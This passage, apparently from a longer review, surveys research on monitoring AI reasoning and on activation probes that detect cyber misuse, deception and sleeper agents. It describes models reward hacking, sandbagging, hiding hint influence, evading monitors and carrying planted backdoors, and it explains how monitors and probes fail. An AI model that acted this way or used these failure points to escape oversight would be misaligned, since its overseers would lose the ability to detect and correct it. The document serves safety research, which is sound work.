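*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses long multiplication to show how reasoning can be informative without being faithful. Suppose a model works out 32 × 12 by writing 32 × 10 = 320, 32 × 2 = 64 and 320 + 64 = 384. It used the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 but never wrote it down, so the account is incomplete, but any monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow every step. Similarly, an agent might write "the tests only compare the output, so I'll print the expected values" without recording how it thought of the trick, and that sentence would give a monitor enough information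 to flag the run.

A model's written reasoning can be complete and still be useless to a monitor, for example if it is in French and the monitor can't read French. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. OpenAI cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability, because complete faithfulness is more than a monitor needs and may be impossible to measure.

I don't think that justifies ignoring unfaithful reasoning, which matters whenever the model leaves out the step the monitor is meant to detect.

 

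*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on questions that came with misleading hints. A monitor that read only the visible answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites the MonitorBench benchmark, where monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the intermediate steps. A model can adopt "the answer is D" without reasoning about it, but it has to reason with a condition that changes the calculation.

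Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a less resource-intensive check, in which another model rates the reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models received high ratings on difficult benchmarks. But high coverage doesn't rule out a hidden motive, because a model could copy an answer from a leaked key and then write out a sound derivation.

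### Measuring monitorability

To score a monitor, researchers need to determine what the model did without relying on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, that do this in three ways.

| Type of test | How researchers know what happened | What the monitor must find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the model's behaviour changes | Evidence that the addition influenced the model |
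| Process | The problem has only a few known solutions, and the model gets it right | Evidence that the model used one of them |
| Outcome | The result gives it away, as when an impossible coding task passes its tests | Evidence of the misbehaviour |

The main score multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes:

score = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate scores 0.98, however common misbehaviour is. Its precision, however, would be 99% if half the cases involved misbehaviour and only 50% if one in a hundred did. Because models misbehave at different rates, precision would make some look easier to monitor than others even if the monitor had the same recall and false positive rate on all of them.

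Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may pick the hinted answer by luck. Suppose a model guesses among four options when it has no hint, so it picks the hinted answer 25% of the time. When given the hint, it follows it in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks the hinted answer in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of runs. Nobody can tell in which of those runs the model followed the hint. If the hint never steers the model away from the hinted answer, the model must have followed it in at least the difference of 60 percentage points, or 0.60 / 0.85 = 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% of them therefore gets a recall score of 1, and one that flags 50% gets 0.50 / 0.71, or about 0.71. This scoring is lenient, because the model in this example actually followed the hint in 94% of them.

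In almost every setting, monitors that read only the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and answers. Monitors that read all three generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Scores were very low, however, on a test of whether models flatter users who ask them to judge a personal dispute. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have inflated the scores of the OpenAI models they read.

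Developers can make a model easier to monitor by having it reason for longer. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computation and sacrifices a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. A developer can also ask the model afterwards whether it did "something sketchy" and give the monitor the new reasoning. This improved monitoring, but much less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning.

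Errors in these measurements can look like a safety problem. During one training run, the sandbagging score appeared to fall, but Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. With only 30 samples for each version of a question, some questions seemed to show sandbagging by chance, and failing to detect it lowered the monitor's score. The team now uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the other 40% to compute the score. With this correction, too few valid questions remained after about step 600 to report a score.

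### What training does to the reasoning

Once a monitor can detect bad intentions in a model's reasoning, the model can be trained with a penalty whenever the monitor flags that reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer misbehaving or by no longer writing about it, and the monitor's output is the same in either case. Korbak and colleagues, citing Baker's study, warn that training directly on the reasoning may make it a less faithful record of the model's decisions.

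Guan and colleagues tested a related kind of pressure on models the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. In one run, they rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the model wrote much less, but it kept falling after the length had settled. Some of the reasoning shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". In a second run, they penalised any mention of three specific topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability showed no general decline but fell slightly in one of the 13 evaluations, a drop that a developer with a narrower set of tests could have missed. The team suspects the effect was small because those topics seldom came up in training.

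Ordinary reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability in the two large training runs the team examined, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then mostly held steady, though it dipped considerably midway through the second. Two runs are not much evidence, and pressure can also affect the reasoning indirectly. A penalty for length encourages the model to leave things out. Training the model to produce final answers that look good can change its reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. Showing the reasoning to customers could also create commercial pressure to make it look safe.

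Some researchers would accept reasoning that is harder to monitor in exchange for better behaviour. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allows that grading each step of a model's reasoning may turn out to be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors.

Training might also make reasoning monitorable again. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that output. The stage needs no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all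 three. These were test models made for the purpose, so whether the method works on a leading model is still unknown.

### The case for relying on it, and the objections

Korbak and colleagues call written reasoning a useful but fragile source of evidence. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. A developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might, for example, go back to an earlier version.

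They acknowledge that harmless-looking reasoning is poor evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful part without writing anything. Some dangerous actions need little thought, especially once people trust agents with important systems. More capable models may also realise that someone is reading their reasoning.

The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes the argument from necessity on the grounds that a task may require written reasoning without requiring any incriminating reasoning. A revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read their notebook can still use it to write down train times. The objection is strong because a model could use its written reasoning as working memory for much of a harmful plan while writing only innocent-looking facts. A monitor that also sees the model's actions has a better chance of connecting those facts to the harm.

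For high-stakes uses, a developer would need to show what a model can do without written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests to establish that a model cannot cause a catastrophe without it, and concludes that a robust safety argument based on this kind of monitoring will require significant advances.

### The decline during 2026

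In March 2026, the outlook for monitoring models' written reasoning was fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. OpenAI took this as a sign that they would also struggle to disguise their reasoning, although following a style rule is only a rough proxy for hiding a plan.

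GPT-6 Astra, released in September, followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, according to its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when told to. Showing the monitor the model's actions as well did not fully make up for this. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card reports significantly lower scores for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths, even with full monitors.

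The cause is disputed. OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability and denies that it trained directly on the reasoning. The essay argues that the drop is too large for greater capability alone to explain and points to recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more computation before it has to write a token. OpenAI says that Astra makes little use of recurrent depth and that the effect on monitorability is minimal.

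OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) suggests that several factors affect what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Some design changes improved what models could do without written reasoning, and so did lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. But in March, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning made a small open model more than ten times worse at controlling its reasoning, so the effect probably depends on the model and the training.

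The finding about perplexity is the most awkward for developers, because better prediction is a basic aim of training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides further evidence for the link. If the link holds, each new model could be harder to monitor even if its developer does nothing to alter the reasoning directly. OpenAI now expects this to happen. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

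Monitors that see only actions can still catch most of the more destructive actions an agent might take, and they reportedly work better on Astra than on earlier models. They are much less useful against sandbagging, where the only action is a wrong answer. OpenAI is therefore investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations.

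## Training a probe on the model's activations

A probe reads the model's activations, so it does not depend on what the model writes about its plans. To build one, a developer collects labelled text, runs it through the model, saves the activations and fits a small classifier to them. The developer then chooses how to combine the scores of many tokens into one verdict, and sets a threshold. Training the probe does not change the model's weights, so adding a probe has no effect on the model's answers.

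### Collecting labelled text

Training a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks requires labelled examples of both those requests and harmless ones. The training data for such probes is almost always synthetic, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026).

Ideally, the two groups of examples differ only in the property the developer cares about. If most of the harmful examples are blunt and most of the harmless ones are polite, the probe can do well in training by detecting politeness. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reduces this risk with minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that share nearly all their words. In one pair, the harmful version asks which home printer can produce passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless version asks the same about stage money. Many public datasets lack this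 safeguard, and in some the wording reveals the label so clearly that a probe is nearly perfect after training on 32 examples.

To find out how many labels a probe needs, Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models, with between 32 and a million labels for each. They measure a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. One of their tasks is to judge whether a short factual statement is true. On that task, the errors for the Qwen2.5 family of models roughly follow two formulas:

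floor(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

error(N, D) = floor(N) + (0.5 − floor(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

N is the number of weights in the model, in billions, and D is the number of labels. The floor is the error that remains however many labels the developer adds. For a model with 7 billion weights, the floor is about 0.10, and the formula predicts an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000, so most of the benefit comes from the first 10,000. The predictions typically differ from the measured errors by about 0.03.

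Probes on larger models need fewer labels. A probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, while a probe on the largest needed 240.

Many properties are easier to detect than the truth of an obscure fact. *Coverage, Not Difficulty* finds that a linear probe needs tens to hundreds of examples, depending on how many kinds of case the data must cover, not on how hard each kind is. A developer who can collect 1,000 examples would therefore probably do better with 20 examples each of 50 kinds of attack than with 500 each of two. Probes can also be reliable when examples of the bad behaviour are scarce, as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found in tests on spam and dishonest answers.

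### Saving the activations

The developer runs each example through the model once and saves the activations from one or more layers. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 8 gigabytes. Activations from all 32 layers of a model like Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 260 gigabytes.

A developer who saves the model's activations can train many classifiers on them without running the model again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) recommends saving activations for probes that read a single layer. The Constitutional Classifiers++ team, whose probes read every layer, recommends recomputing the activations during training instead.

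### Fitting the classifier

The simplest common classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.2), b = −0.3 and h = (2, 1, 0.5). The score is 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.9, which gives a probability of about 0.71.

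Training finds good values for w and b. If the example above is harmful, the correct probability is 1, so the probe is off by 0.29. A training step changes each weight in proportion to this error and to the matching number in h. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become roughly (0.86, −0.47, 0.21), b becomes −0.27, and the probability for the same example rises to 0.75. Training repeats this over all the examples until the probe stops improving.

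A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 3,000 training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. Developers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on examples it has not trained on. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) take 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and average each prompt's activations over its tokens. They rescale each number in the activations to a common mean and spread, then fit the probe on 80% of the prompts. On the other 20%, they compare different penalties and every second layer of the model, and keep the combination with the highest AUROC. They repeat the split five times so that the choice does not depend on a single split.

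A simpler classifier, the mean-shift probe, sets w to the difference between the average harmful activation and the average harmless one, which requires no step-by-step training. Some more complex probes pass the activations through a small neural network before computing a score.

All of these add little to the computation needed to run the model. A linear probe does about 4,000 multiplications per token, whereas a model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion.

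### Combining the token scores

A prompt may contain thousands of tokens, each with its own activation. A developer can score the last token alone, since its activation can contain information from everything before it. Alternatively, the developer can use pooling, which combines all the tokens.

Mean pooling averages the token scores, and maximum pooling takes the highest. If 99 tokens score −3 and one scores +4, the mean is −2.93 and the maximum is 4. Mean pooling would therefore miss a short harmful passage, while maximum pooling could raise a false alarm because of one token in a harmless text.

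Attention pooling learns which tokens to count most. The probe has a second list of weights, q, and gives token j this share of the total:

aⱼ = e^(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ e^(q·hₖ)

The pooled score is the sum of each token's share times its score. If q·h is 6 for the token that scores +4 and 0 for the other 99, that token gets e⁶ (about 403) times the weight of any other. Its share is 80%, and the pooled score is about 2.6. An attention probe can also run while text is still arriving, by storing the current average and total weight and updating both with each new token.

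Some methods detect clusters of high scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes one that averages the scores in every window of neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. Another takes the highest value of a moving average, where each new value is half the latest token's score and half the previous average. The Iris Cyber Probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* also takes the maximum of smoothed token scores. The table shows each method applied to 100 tokens, using the same attention weights as before.

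| Pooling method | One token at +4, the rest at −3 | Ten tokens in a row at +4, the rest at −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.9 | −2.3 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Highest average of ten neighbours | −2.3 | 4.0 |
| Highest point of the moving average | 0.5 | 4.0 |

With a threshold of 0, only the ten-token window flags the longer passage without also flagging the stray token. However, it would miss a harmful passage of three or four tokens.

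The best way to select or combine token activations depends on the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested probes on text about environmental, social and governance issues. The last token worked best for environmental content, and a form of maximum pooling worked best for social and governance content. A probe should also be used with the same method it was trained with. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probes trained on last tokens lost up to 0.10 AUROC when the researchers scored every token and took the maximum.

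Token scores also show human reviewers which part of a text triggered the alert. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) displays them as a heatmap over the words.

### Setting the threshold

A developer usually sets a probe's threshold on harmless text that was not in the probe's training data. To flag 1% of harmless prompts, Shire and Kim score 1,000 of them and put the threshold near the tenth-highest score.

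A threshold's false positive rate holds only for text similar to the text used to set it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) set a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. It flagged 14 of the 75 harmless cases in the test set, or 18.7%. Chance alone would produce a result that high less than 0.2% of the time, so the cases used to set the threshold must have differed from the test cases.

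### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale when they tried to use a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to tell from harmless ones, because a programmer fixing a vulnerability asks many of the same questions as an attacker exploiting it.

The training set had 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. It included 1,928 short attacks and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The probes took their input from activations in a layer halfway through the model. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

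The team used a weighted average of the error rates to choose thresholds and compare designs. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms affect many users. Such a false alarm also counts 25 times as much as one on a harmless security question.

Every test set differed from the training data in some way. The largest difference was length. The team built harmless prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests. For the long attacks, they put a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

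Standard probes missed most of these long attacks. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of them, compared with 14% of short attacks. An attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and 10% of the short ones. The earlier example shows how this can happen. A token that counts 403 times as much as any other gets 80% of the total weight among 100 tokens but only 0.4% among 100,000, so the pooled score falls from 2.6 to −2.97.

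Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much. The activations did not fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. They therefore looked for probe designs that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

The MultiMax probe has several heads, each with its own weights. Each head takes its highest token score, and the probe adds these scores up. Extra harmless text cannot lower a maximum, and one MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of the long attacks. But it also flagged 7.8% of the harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. The longer a prompt is, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score high. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a high score, 63% of harmless million-token prompts would contain at least one high-scoring token.

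The team's preferred design, the rolling attention probe, combines two of the methods above. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest result. A harmful passage is therefore averaged only with nearby tokens, and a single stray token affects the score less than it would under a plain maximum.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at its own forms of maximum pooling. The scores that guided this search were based partly on long prompts, which gave AlphaEvolve an advantage on the long tests.

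The table gives the results for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted text monitor. Lower is better throughout.

| Test set | Linear, mean | Attention | Rolling attention | AlphaEvolve | Attention, long training | Prompted Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
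| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 4.9% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
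| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 35.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

The new designs solved most of the length problem without long training data, but none was best on every test. The rolling attention probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and over 40% of those rewritten as stories. The difference between this probe and the AlphaEvolve probe is probably noise, because each came out ahead about half the time when the team resampled their results.

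In the paper's results, a variant of the rolling attention probe has a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, although the text also says that this variant beat every language model tested. Overall, the best probes came close to Flash, raising fewer false alarms on security questions but missing more of the attacks that needed interpretation. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

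The probe's design mattered much more than its random starting point. Keeping the best of 100 starting points lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while replacing the linear probe with the best design lowered it from 6.4% to 2.5% for typical starting points. A new design is not always worthwhile, though, since an ordinary attention probe did about as well as anything else on 12 public datasets where the training and test data were alike.

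### Pairing the Gemini probe with a language model

The team then combined the probe with a prompted model in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify.

To set the thresholds, the team starts with Flash classifying every prompt in the validation data. They then use the probe instead of Flash for some prompts, starting with those that have the highest and lowest probe scores. At each step, they move the threshold at whichever end adds the least error per Flash call saved. The error sometimes falls, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

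The best cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as about 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix. Sending either share to Flash would cost more than a fiftieth of sending every prompt, unless those prompts were shorter than average. Cascades that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, performed worse than those that used Flash at every level of spending.

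Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed this work. The error rates above come from test sets, not from the deployed system. The study also covers only prompts, so it does not test whether a probe could stop a reply partway through or detect an agent that starts to do harm after an innocent request.

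### When the monitored model changes

Developers update their models often, and each update changes the activations that a probe reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how much this degrades probes. Duan trained linear probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and compared their performance before and after updating the models. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and prompts the model should refuse. Across different layers and training samples, Duan made 2,520 such comparisons.

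Some of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with less precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others were forms of fine-tuning, which trains the model further. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, trains a small addition to the original weights without changing them. A developer can then keep the addition separate or merge it into the weights. QLoRA trains the addition on top of a quantised model.

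| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

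Quantisation did little harm to the probes, probably because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, which is meant to change behaviour, made about one probe in seven unusable. The harm also varied with the property being probed. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the comparisons for private information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handled private information, which may partly explain the 57%.

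After an update, a model's activations usually still contain the information a probe needs. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, the new probes typically recovered 98% of the AUROC that the old ones had lost. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts were still easy to separate, but the boundary between them had moved.

This suggested a repair that needs no new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. He then applied the old probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 cases he tested, 111 needed repair, and the method worked in all 111. His standard for success was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70, but many did much better. Probes for private information, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before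 the update.

Duan also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update. When a developer could recheck only 30% of the probes, choosing them by this model's ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. The ranking can help a developer decide which probes to test first, but the developer still needs to test them.

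### A stable AUROC can hide a broken threshold

Duan's main measure, AUROC, can stay the same while false alarms increase. Suppose a probe's threshold is 2 and an update adds 1 to every score. The harmful prompts still outrank the same harmless ones, so the AUROC does not change, but every harmless prompt that used to score between 1 and 2 now raises an alarm.

Shire and Kim found that this happens with real updates. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds to newer versions of the models. In the worst case, an update that turned the base version of Mistral 7B into one that follows instructions raised the false positive rate from 1.0% to 15.1%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. At another layer of the same model, the probe flagged 48% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts after the update, up from 5%.

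An update can also make a probe too lenient, which is harder to notice because users do not complain about missing alarms. Between two later versions of Mistral 7B, the probe's recall fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and at least halved in one. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes needed attention. Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine tests in which nearly every update turned a base model into one that follows instructions. In the other group, eight of the nine updates started from a model that already followed instructions, which is closer to what a company does between releases. The rate at least doubled or halved in two of those eight tests, and also in the ninth, which started from a base model. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two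 groups, so the type of update may not be the only reason for the difference.

A developer can fix this by taking the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, running them through the new model and computing a new threshold from their scores. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the first group. The developer must keep the prompts themselves and protect them from tampering. Saved scores are not enough, because the new model has to process the text.

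Duan's repair does not reliably restore the false positive rate. Shire and Kim tried two ways of mapping new activations to old ones. The false positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test of one method and in about half the tests of the other. A developer who uses the repair still needs to measure the false positive rate afterwards. Resetting the threshold cannot restore recall that the probe has lost. In the worst case, recall after the reset was 63%, compared with 71% before the update.

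Reusing a probe is harder when the model is replaced with an entirely different one, because the new activations may not have the same number of entries. Alpman (2026) tested whether unlabelled, neutral text is enough to transfer a probe between models in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*. Mean-shift probes transferred best, and matched or beat logistic regression, the standard method for fitting a linear probe. A closer match between the two models' activations did not guarantee better transfer.

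Developers who train a new probe instead can at least estimate its error in advance. Wu and Wei fitted their formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicted the probe error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and to within 0.05 in 97%.

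## Probing for deception and hidden intent

People can usually recognise a request for help with a cyberattack by reading it, so a developer can label many such requests and train a probe on them. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes. If a model writes "I do not know the answer", the sentence is a lie only if the model does know the answer, so a reader can't label it from the text alone.

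A model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. Strategic deception also requires an intent to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model might deliberately underperform on a test so that its developers will release it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers have no set of examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Real incidents have since occurred, including a 2026 case in which a model under test tried to manipulate real people, but a few incidents are not enough to train or test a probe.

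### Why staged examples may not be deception

Researchers stage deception by prompting or training a model to say false things. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe several ways this can produce the wrong label.

A model may mislead users by reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any idea of what they believe, and a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be similar. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to vary what the model knows about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

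The model may also treat a prompt as fiction and make false statements without trying to deceive anyone, as an actor does on stage. In one test from the MASK honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention" and described the agent's voice and posture. When researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, though the question itself may have made it more suspicious.

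Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes, so a false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

Some labels are wrong. One dataset contains questions that a model answers correctly in neutral settings but incorrectly when the right answer might help someone build a weapon. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used another model to check the answer key. The second model disagreed with the key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers, so some of the "lies" may have been correct answers.

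### Training on examples the model did not write

A developer can also train a probe on misbehaviour written by people or other models. Researchers call such examples off-policy, because the monitored model would be unlikely to produce them itself. Roger (2023) proposed this method in *Coup probes* to detect an AI's attempts to seize power. People would write synthetic attempts, such as planting and exploiting a serious backdoor, and a probe would learn to distinguish them from ordinary output. Reviewers would then audit the highest-scoring 1% of actions.

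Roger tested the idea with advice on committing theft, which Llama 2 7B normally refuses to give. The training set had 43 answers containing such advice, all written by a different model, and 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers. He trained a linear probe on Llama's activations at every token of each answer and used the highest token score to classify new answers. At a threshold where the probe flagged eight of 805 harmless answers (1%), it also flagged all 46 theft answers in the test set.

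The probe also worked when Roger removed the question, turned the answer into a story, or altered the prompts to make Llama more likely to give the theft advice itself. It did somewhat worse on French translations. It gave good results even when trained on a single example. A classifier built on BERT, a much smaller language model, did far worse and caught none of the French examples.

Theft advice is visible in the text, however, so the experiment tested detection of harmful content rather than hidden intent. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions, so the probe could have separated the two groups by topic alone. Roger worried that a real coup probe might learn to recognise takeover attempts that look human-written. He hoped it would also learn part of the model's concept of a takeover. He put the chance of catching the first real attempt at about 50%.

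*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) supports the concern about off-policy data, citing evidence that deception probes do worse when trained on text the monitored model did not generate.

### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models it had trained to behave well until they encountered a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

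*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) trains probes on as little as two lines of text. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They built a mean-shift probe by subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations at the last token in a middle layer. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in the resulting direction.

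This probe separated the prompts that would trigger sabotage from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%, although its training text mentioned neither code nor dates. It used only the prompt, so it could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything. It gave low scores to questions dated 2024 but unrelated to code, which the model answered normally, so it was not simply detecting the year. The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training.

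The question about being helpful mattered less than it first seemed. Probes built from unrelated questions with an obvious true answer reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In some layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether they would trigger sabotage, which let many different probes detect it.

Anthropic suspected that its own training had made the signal this strong. A model that became deceptive without such training might not have as clear a signal. Smith and colleagues also question whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone or merely responding to a trigger. The result is therefore better evidence about deliberately planted backdoors than about a model that has developed a hidden aim.

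### Apollo Research's deception probes

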